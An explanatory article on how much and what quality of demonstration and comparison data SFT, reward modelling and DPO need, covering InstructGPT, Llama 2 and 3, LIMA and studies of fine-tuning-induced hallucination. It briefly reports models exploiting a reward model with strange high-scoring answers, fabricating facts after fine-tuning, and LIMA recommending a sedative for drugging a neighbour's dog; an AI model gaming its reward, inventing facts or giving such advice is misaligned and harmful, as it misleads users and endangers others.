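# How much data, and how good, supervised fine-tuning and preference training need in language model alignment

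## What are demonstrations and comparisons, and how does training use them?

In pretraining, a developer trains a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions as easily as with an answer. Two more kinds of training usually turn a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it from judgements that one answer is better than another. Someone has to produce the data for both, so a developer has to decide how much of each kind to obtain and how good it needs to be.

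A prompt with one answer to imitate is a demonstration. A prompt with two answers and a label saying which is better is a comparison, or preference pair, and its two answers go by the names "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models after pretraining, illustrates a comparison with a question about the sky. Here is that prompt, with reworded answers, as it would sit in each kind of dataset:

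| Dataset | Prompt | Stored answer or answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence. | Air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight much more than the long red ones. |
| Comparisons | Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence. | **Chosen:** Air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight much more than the long red ones. **Rejected:** It's blue because of how light and the air interact, which is really just physics. |

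The "chosen" answer in a pair is only the better of the two. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both answers can be wrong and the model can still learn from the label. Comparisons are also easier to collect than demonstrations, since most people can pick the better of two answers faster than they can write a good one.

### The SFT loss

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstrated answer. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each token a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ that depends on the prompt and on the answer so far. The loss for one demonstration is the summed negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

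$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training changes $\theta$ to make this number smaller on average over the dataset. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.7, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Tokens to which the model gave low probability therefore have the most influence on training. The sum usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns only to produce the response.

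The loss rewards only the probability the model gives to the exact token in the demonstration. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes this as a target distribution with probability 1 on the written token and 0 on every other token. If the demonstration begins "Air molecules", the loss rewards neither "Gas molecules" nor "Cheese molecules", but it doesn't penalize either one directly. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), which analyses the same loss in pretraining, shows that the other tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one.

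So the loss doesn't indicate which departures from the demonstration matter. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests this by swapping single tokens in worked solutions to reasoning problems and checking whether the final answer is still correct. Replacing "calculate" with "determine" does no harm, while other swaps make the answer wrong, yet standard SFT gives both kinds of token equal weight. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already given this as a reason to train on human preferences, because maximum-likelihood training treats an invented fact and an unexpected synonym as the same sort of error. They also objected that the loss pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including poor ones.

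### From a preference to a score

A comparison does say something about which differences matter, but only as a verdict on two whole answers. To train on it, one needs a formula that connects verdicts to numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is

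$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the answer about scattering has a score of 2 and the vague one a score of 1. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and $1/1.37$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

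This is an assumption about people, which Lambert calls a useful approximation that stayed in use because it worked. One number per answer cannot represent a circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A), although a group of annotators can easily produce one.

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score $r_\phi(x, y)$. Its loss on one comparison, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, is the negative log of the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the label:

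$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the rejected answer scores one point higher. The label determines only which score is subtracted from the other, so overwhelming and marginal preferences count the same. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin term that required a wider gap for strong preferences. The Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

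### The reference model, the KL penalty and beta

Once there is a reward model, the assistant can train against it by reinforcement learning: it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the ones that scored well. The danger is that the reward model is accurate only on answers fairly like those in its training data. Push hard enough on the score and the assistant ends up with strange answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model, and call it the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The training objective is the average score minus a charge for moving away from it:

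$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence is the log of how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the reference model, averaged over answers the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models have the same distribution of answers, and it grows as the distributions become more different. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers within the range where the reward model can be trusted.

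Beta ($\beta$) sets the size of the penalty for a given log-ratio. OpenAI used $\beta = 0.02$ for InstructGPT. At that value, one extra point of score, enough to turn an even contest into a 73% preference, offsets the penalty for a log-ratio of 50. Over a 100-token answer, that is an average rise of about 65% in the probability of each token, which gives the model a lot of freedom. At $\beta = 0.2$, the same point offsets the penalty for a rise of only 5% per token.

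### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has a known best solution for any reward function $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it up or down according to the score, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the total is one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also run backwards, to give the score in terms of the model. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the best model's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's probability of the same answer. Then

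$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with $\rho_\theta$ as the same ratio for the model in training, gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

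The assistant now serves as its own reward model. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which training has changed its probability. At the first step, the assistant and the reference model are identical, so every score is zero and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one raises the implied preference for the chosen answer from 50% to only 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is roughly 10% per token when spread over 100 tokens.

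Each DPO training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. SFT never deliberately makes an answer less likely, and this difference seems to matter. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with plain SFT on the chosen summaries in a Reddit summarization task. The SFT run barely improved on the model it started from. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time.

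The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it also falls if both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one drops further. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this happens in practice, and the lost probability has to go to answers that appear in neither column of the dataset. He adds that nobody knows well how much harm this does.

### InstructGPT

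The recipe that made these stages standard came from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a base model, and hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was not new (the summarization work of 2020 used the same steps), but the earlier language-model work had mostly kept to a single task. The InstructGPT prompts came from customers and contractors and covered whatever people asked for. Three datasets fed three stages:

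| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied | What the stage produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | One written answer per prompt | The SFT model |
| 2. Reward modelling | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers per prompt | A reward model with 6 billion parameters |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompts | InstructGPT |

Many of the 12,725 items in the first row are not independent. Contractors wrote template instructions with several worked examples each, and the team built multiple training items from a single instruction by using different subsets of its examples. The answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens on contractors' own prompts. The 33,207 in the second row is a number of prompts, and each prompt yields many comparisons. A ranking of 4 answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so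 the dataset contains roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which the team dropped. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within one pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch fixed this.

The third stage used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the KL penalty limited how far training moved the model from the SFT model.

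Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. SFT alone produced part of the gain, and training on the comparisons added more. During SFT, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, but human ratings of the model's answers kept improving with further passes, which supports the complaint about the SFT loss. The team trained for 16 passes.

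### On-policy data

In most of the InstructGPT comparisons, both answers came from the SFT model itself. Such data is called on-policy, meaning that the model being trained, or a very recent version of it, wrote the answers. (In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model.) PPO is strictly on-policy because it keeps sampling new answers from the model as the model changes. The term is looser for comparisons. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy, and describes a common compromise in which the developer generates one batch of answers before training starts, because using a judge throughout training is expensive.

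Comparing the model's own answers helps for two reasons, even when better ones may be available elsewhere. First, the reward model will have to rank answers the assistant actually writes, and training it to tell an expert's essay from gibberish prepares it poorly for ranking two middling drafts. Second, lowering the probability of a mistake the model would never have made changes its behaviour very little, whereas its typical mistakes have probability that can shift to better answers.

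DPO's reference model should also assign a reasonably high probability to the answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues did not have the model that generated the answers in Anthropic's public set of 170,000 dialogues. They therefore fine-tuned their own model on the chosen answers first, to bring it closer to the data, and then ran DPO.

None of this applies to demonstrations. SFT starts from a base model, whose own answers are rarely worth imitating, and the SFT loss does not compare two answers.

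Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared training methods on toy problems and on full language models. Sampling answers from the model being trained (on-policy data) and training it to make bad answers less likely each beat pure imitation, and doing both helped more than either alone. The advantage was largest when the reference model rarely wrote the best answers. When it already wrote them often, imitation from a fixed dataset did well enough.

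For some models, on-policy data is the worse choice, at least at first. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several small models with DPO, either on their own answers or on a fixed set of answers from other models, with the same automatic judge labelling both. They scored each model by how often a second automatic judge preferred its answers to a standard set, with a correction for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained heavily as an assistant, rose from 24.6% to 34.0% on its own answers but only to 27.7% on the fixed set. Zephyr-7B, which had been through SFT alone, rose from 8.1% to 13.7% on its own answers and to 20.8% on the fixed set. After the round on the fixed set, a second round on its own answers took Zephyr to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for more training on the fixed set. Their explanation is that a less trained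 model first needs a wider variety of answers than it can produce itself. The evidence comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and from automatic judges, so the exact ratios may not carry over to larger systems.

Some developers have recently skipped on-policy answers. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the theory that the difference between the two answers matters more than which model produced them.

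## Why is a good demonstration harder to obtain than a comparison?

Judging two answers is quicker and cheaper than writing one. Researchers have also argued for comparisons on the grounds that demonstrations take more skill to produce, arbitrarily favour one good answer over others, limit the model to their writers' ability, and can teach it to make things up. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

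### The generation-verification gap

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. A completed sudoku can be checked in a minute but may take an hour to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different classes, which would mean that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. A task has a generation-verification gap if a rule for scoring answers is simpler than a procedure for writing high-scoring ones.

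In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used this gap to explain a puzzle in preference training. A developer can train the assistant directly on comparisons, or first train a reward model on them and then use it to score new answers from the assistant. The reward model can't add information, because it learned from the same comparisons and no person looks at the new answers. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same assistant if the reward model and the assistant can represent the same scoring rules and training finds the exact optimum.

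Yet training a reward model first works better in practice than running DPO directly on human comparisons. In experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, the assistant generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. This beat DPO on the original human comparisons, with the same starting model and number of training steps, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate across dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for the new summaries barely changed the result, which is evidence against the idea that the extra samples alone explain the improvement.

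Their explanation is that a reward model has less to learn. It gives a finished answer a single score, $r(x, y)$. An assistant has to choose every next token, and the value of a token depends on all the ways the answer could continue from there. With $\beta$ set to 1, that value is

$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{y' \text{ starting with } y_{\le t}} e^{\,r(x, y')}$$

DPO has to learn these values for every partial answer directly from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A learner only needs examples of routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall to recognize a successful route, but it needs to know which way to turn at every point to walk the maze itself.

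This explanation requires that the task's scoring rule be simpler than the best way of writing answers, and that training can learn simple scoring rules from fewer examples than complicated ones. If so, the advantage should disappear when the difference in complexity does. Swamy and colleagues removed that difference in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and the advantage shrank to about one point. Then they scored full summaries by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of one particular human summary appear in the right order. The advantage disappeared under this rule, since applying it requires the human summary for each post, and anyone who has that summary can copy it.

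This is good evidence about what a model can learn from a fixed set of comparisons, at least for summarization. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because the experiments did not measure how much skill a person needs to write or judge a summary. The claim about people therefore rests on analogy and everyday experience.

### Many right answers

A demonstration also has to be one particular answer, although most prompts have many good ones. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally good answers, and a model already writes each of them with probability 1/1,000, so there is nothing left to improve. A demonstration of any one of them still gives a loss of 6.9, and the training step makes that answer more likely and the other 999 less likely.

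This mostly adds noise. A different writer would have pulled the model towards a different answer, and if the writers choose evenly among the 1,000, the pulls cancel out on average. The model needs more demonstrations to average out the noise, but it doesn't learn anything false. With one demonstration per prompt and many passes through the data, the averaging has to come from similar prompts, and it will be incomplete.

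In the essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) calls this perhaps the most intuitive argument against SFT, but doubts it because SFT works very well in practice. He adds a version that averaging wouldn't fix, in which the writer may insist on a phrasing that is hard for the model to learn when the model already has an equally valid one. Comparisons between the model's own answers avoid this problem because the wording is already the model's. If both answers are equally good, the label is random and favors neither on average.

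### The writers' ceiling

A model trained by imitation also seems to take on the limits of the people it imitates. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLAMA 2*, Meta's report on its second generation of open models, that even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write, and that SFT teaches the model all of this variation, including the badly written answers. They also say that the best annotators' writing ability caps the model's performance, but that judging has no such cap, since people who can't paint can still criticize a painting.

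They did not test the cap, but they do show that the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive rounds of preference training. That supports the complaint about badly written answers, though the evidence is weak because it relies on reward scores, which the model was trained to raise. The DPO experiments on Reddit summaries are more relevant, since GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones more than half the time.

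The writers' skill is probably not a strict ceiling. If writers make different mistakes, the most probable answer under a model trained on all their work can contain fewer mistakes than any one writer's work. The writer may also be a stronger model, in which case the ceiling is that model's level. But a developer who relies on human writers and wants better answers than they can write has reason to look beyond demonstrations.

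### Demonstrations and made-up facts

A demonstration can be well written and true and still do harm. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 talk, using an example that The Decoder reports. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the base model picked up this fact in pretraining, SFT teaches it to use the fact; otherwise, SFT teaches it to produce a film title without the information to support it. Conversely, a demonstration that answers "I don't know" teaches the model to withhold the answer if it did pick it up in pretraining.

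The writer of a demonstration can't tell which facts the base model already knows, because nobody has a list of them. Goldberg, whose essay sets out Schulman's argument, points out that memorizing one unfamiliar fact is harmless, but a model that generalizes from such examples learns to make up plausible answers. The problem arises when the model must answer from memory, not when it summarizes a supplied text. Having another company's model write the demonstrations doesn't solve it, since that model knows different facts.

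Goldberg concluded that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, in which invented answers should eventually score badly. A reader commented under the essay that OpenAI's InstructGPT results suggested the opposite, because the SFT models made things up less than both the base models and the models after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the SFT model did better than the reinforcement learning model only at the largest size. Neither side had a controlled experiment at that stage.

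Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, supplied one. They took short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization, and tested what Google's PaLM 2-S base model already knew. The model tried each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. For each prompt it gave one answer by always taking the most probable token, and 16 by random sampling. This sorted the facts into four groups:

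- **Highly known:** the most probable answer was always right.
- **Maybe known:** it was right for some prompts.
- **Weakly known:** only random sampling ever gave the right answer.
- **Unknown:** the model never gave the right answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size from each group and tested it on new questions. One version of each run stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. The other continued for 50 passes, until the model had memorized everything.

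| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, stopped early | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

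In the bottom row, the model memorized unfamiliar but true facts, then answered incorrectly nearly half of the questions it had always gotten right before. It also got worse at kinds of questions that were not in the training set.

This effect takes a while to appear, however. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, removing the unknown facts from a mixed set made almost no difference. The best training set consisted of facts the model half remembered, rather than the most familiar ones, and no writer could tell by looking at a fact whether the model half remembered it.

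In a set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and longer training stopped lowering this figure. But the model now answered only 58.7% of questions, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, down from 43%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

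The study used one model and one-line answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern in small Qwen and Llama models. In their main setting, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. They reduced the drop to about 2 points by adding a KL penalty, similar to the one in preference training, that kept the model's output close to that of an earlier copy. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

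Kaplan and colleagues also doubt Schulman's explanation that learning unfamiliar facts creates a general habit of guessing. To test it, they taught a model the countries of invented places, some with names spliced together from real ones, like "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes for names. If Schulman's explanation were right, both kinds should do similar harm. But training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, compared with no more than 4 for a million coded ones. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

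This is convincing about forgetting, but their measure only covers questions the model could answer before, and Schulman was also worried about questions it never could. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering those. They took 3,468 prompts with answers from Open Assistant, a public crowd-written dataset, and split each answer into separate claims. For every factual claim, they asked the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model five questions, twice each, to see whether it could recall the claim consistently. It failed on about a fifth of them. Another model then rewrote the answers without those claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

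Rewriting the answers made the fine-tuned model more reliable, but it also refused far more often. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original answers refused 4 times, and evidence supported 36% of its claims. The model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252 times, and evidence supported 56% of its claims. The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Having the base model write the answers didn't help, because it also fabricates claims.

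A follow-up experiment by Becker and colleagues bears directly on the disputed habit of guessing. They built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied which factual claims stayed in the other answers. The model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when trained on only known claims, 13 when half the claims were unknown to it, and 4 when all were. Forgetting doesn't easily explain this. It seems that demonstrations that go beyond the model's knowledge can cancel the effect of the refusals in the same training set. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding consistent with this, that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers its training data gave to unfamiliar questions. Forgetting and a habit of guessing may well both be real. But the refusal result comes from one small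 model and one dataset, and the number of claims per answer also varied somewhat between the three sets.

Later training can repair some of this. Becker and colleagues tested the public versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that refusals rose from 9 after SFT to 200 after DPO, while the share of claims that were supported rose from 31% to 46%. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta addressed the problem earlier for Llama 3, during fine-tuning, by keeping its examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

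### How much information each label carries

Demonstrations are harder to obtain, but each one can carry much more information than a comparison. If the model gives each token of a 100-token demonstration a probability of one half, the demonstration carries 100 bits. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit, and only 0.84 bits on average if the outcome was 73% predictable. More detailed labels carry a little more. Llama 2's annotators could prefer either answer with one of four strengths, which makes eight outcomes and at most three bits. A full ranking of nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's annotators ranked for one prompt, contains 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from the others.

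Many of the bits in a demonstration only record which of several equally good wordings was chosen, so the raw ratio of bits overstates how much more a demonstration teaches than a comparison. Demonstrations also contain no negative examples. Goldberg argues from learning theory that a careless teacher who only shows correct answers can leave out important cases, and the learner may settle on a wrong rule without finding out. A learner that proposes its own answers and is told which ones are wrong can catch the mistake.

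A judge comparing answers can only choose among those a model has already written. In 35% of the comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2's safety training, both answers were unsafe, so the chosen answer was unsafe too. Goldberg similarly argues that if a model never writes "I don't know", no judge can reward it for doing so, and he suggests teaching the phrase with some demonstrations first.

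### Llama 2's demonstration campaign

Many on the Llama 2 team initially preferred demonstrations for their denser signal, but Touvron and colleagues report that the team moved away from them. The team started with public instruction data but found that many third-party collections lacked quality and variety, especially for dialogue. It therefore set aside millions of these examples and paid vendors for new ones, in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. One prompt asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each. Another asked for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator wrote a polite refusal.

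The first several thousand of these examples notably improved the results, though the report doesn't include a figure for the gain. Data from different vendors and annotation platforms led to markedly different models, so paying for human writing did not guarantee quality. The team decided that tens of thousands of examples were enough and stopped at 27,540.

The team compared human answers with the SFT model's answers by hand on 180 examples and was surprised to find that the model's were often as good. It concluded that it could shift annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons, and eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. It collected them in weekly batches, using answers from the latest versions of the model to keep the data on-policy.

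The check was small, and the published result is no more precise than "often." It fits the idea of a writers' ceiling, because a model that already writes as well as its annotators can learn little from more of their work. The differences between vendors suggest that better writers might still have helped, so the result doesn't show that demonstrations had nothing more to teach.

### Llama 3's editing step

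Meta combined the two kinds of label for Llama 3 in 2024. Annotators compared two answers from different models and could then improve the one they preferred, by editing it directly or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

Editing a model's draft takes less skill than writing an answer from nothing, because the editor only has to fix what is wrong. Most of the wording stays the model's own, so training on the edited answer does less to change harmless choices of phrase. Editing also helps when both answers in a comparison are bad, because it can add a good one. The problem of unfamiliar facts remains, since an editor who corrects a date may well insert one the model doesn't know.

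### When quality labels add to examples

A developer can also keep examples as they are and label each one as good or bad. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, studied how much such labels can help in a simplified statistical setting. The learner sees $n$ samples from a distribution with an unknown parameter, along with a label for each sample that depends on the same parameter. The error of the best estimate normally shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ without labels, so halving it takes four times as much data. Labels can make the error shrink like $1/n$, so that halving it takes only twice as much data.

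Take a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre $\mu$, where a sample counts as good if it lies within a distance $c$ of the centre. Each good sample $x$ then proves that $\mu$ lies between $x - c$ and $x + c$. The overlap of all these intervals is

$$\max_{\text{good } x} x - c \;<\; \mu \;<\; \min_{\text{good } x} x + c$$

With more samples, the outermost good ones get closer to the edges of the good region at a rate of $1/n$, and the interval around $\mu$ shrinks at the same rate.

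This only works if the labels follow the rule without error and the learner rules out every value of $\mu$ that contradicts any of them. If the labels are noisy, so that a sample near the edge may receive either label, the rate goes back to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Noisy labels can still reduce the error, but they don't make it shrink faster as $n$ grows. Even with perfect labels, a learner that uses a smooth loss, such as the sigmoid loss of a reward model, keeps the slow rate and may settle on the wrong answer. In practice, annotators disagree and training uses smooth losses, so developers have little reason to expect the fast rate.

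Jourdan and Flammarion also show that neither labels on single samples nor comparisons between pairs are always more informative. For example, if waiting times follow an exponential distribution, shorter waits are more probable than longer ones whatever the average. Learning which of two waits is more probable therefore reveals nothing about the average, while learning whether each wait's probability density exceeds a fixed threshold does. In other cases, the comparison is more informative.

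### Where judging fails

Even if judging is easier than writing, it may still be hard. Touvron and colleagues asked their annotators how much better the chosen answer was, and then checked how often the reward models picked the same answer in comparisons held out from training:

| Annotator's verdict on the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness comparisons | Safety model, safety comparisons |
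| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models did little better than chance on the closest pairs. Their low accuracy could mean that the labels were inconsistent or that the models missed real differences. Touvron and colleagues mention both subjectivity and subtle details, and report that annotators also agree with one another less on similar answers. This matters more as an assistant improves, because once its obviously bad answers are gone, more of the comparisons will be close.

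Comparing answers is harder when the annotator doesn't already know the facts. The ROUGE-L experiment removed the advantage of judging by making the judge need the answer in advance, and an annotator judging answers about an obscure person's life has much the same problem. To check biographies, Becker and colleagues had to split each one into single claims and compare every claim with the person's Wikipedia page. An annotator in a hurry will do less, and may prefer a fluent answer with made-up facts to a duller one that is accurate. That could be why the InstructGPT models made up more after reinforcement learning than after SFT, but the published comparison doesn't establish the cause.

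Long technical answers are hard to judge because a proof or a program can look right throughout and fail because of one line. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker treats supervising hard tasks as in some sense the same problem as supervising an agent smarter than oneself. Someone who can't find the error in a proof would probably find it even harder to write a correct one, so asking for a demonstration instead doesn't avoid the difficulty. But training on a mistaken comparison does harm, because it makes the convincing error more likely and the correct answer less likely.

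## How many demonstrations does supervised fine-tuning need?

The number of demonstrations needed depends on what they have to teach. A base model can learn to answer like an assistant from about a thousand, but its accuracy at mathematics may still be rising after several thousand. A model that has to handle many kinds of work needs examples of each. A stronger base model needs fewer demonstrations because it has less left to learn.

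### LIMA

Llama 2's developers stopped at 27,540 demonstrations in 2023. Two months before they published, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, had argued that 1,000 could be enough. (The name stands for "Less Is More for Alignment".) They took the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's first generation of base models, and trained it with the ordinary SFT loss and no preference training. Their examples came from six places:

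| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange forums on science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Other Stack Exchange forums | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Prompts and answers by the team itself | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |

The team wanted varied prompts but answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. On Stack Exchange, they sampled across topics, took the highest-scoring questions, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because the most popular posts are often jokes. In 13 examples, the answer refused a harmful request, fully or in part.

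Counting examples exaggerates the difference in size between LIMA's training set and InstructGPT's. LIMA's thousand answers averaged nearly 700 tokens, whereas many of InstructGPT's were only a sentence or so.

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 300 new prompts, 230 from team members who had not written training prompts and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and chose the better one or called a tie. LIMA won or tied 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. The team graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated 25 excellent, 19 adequate and 6 failures.

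These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so crowd workers still preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. The team also acknowledges that the two groups of prompt writers had talked a good deal beforehand, which may have made the test prompts more like the training prompts. The model was not robust, either. It responded safely to only 6 of 10 openly or covertly malicious requests, and it recommended a sedative to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

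The team then varied the data while training a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, filtering for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange examples also earned higher grades than the same number from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, though the two sites differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades.

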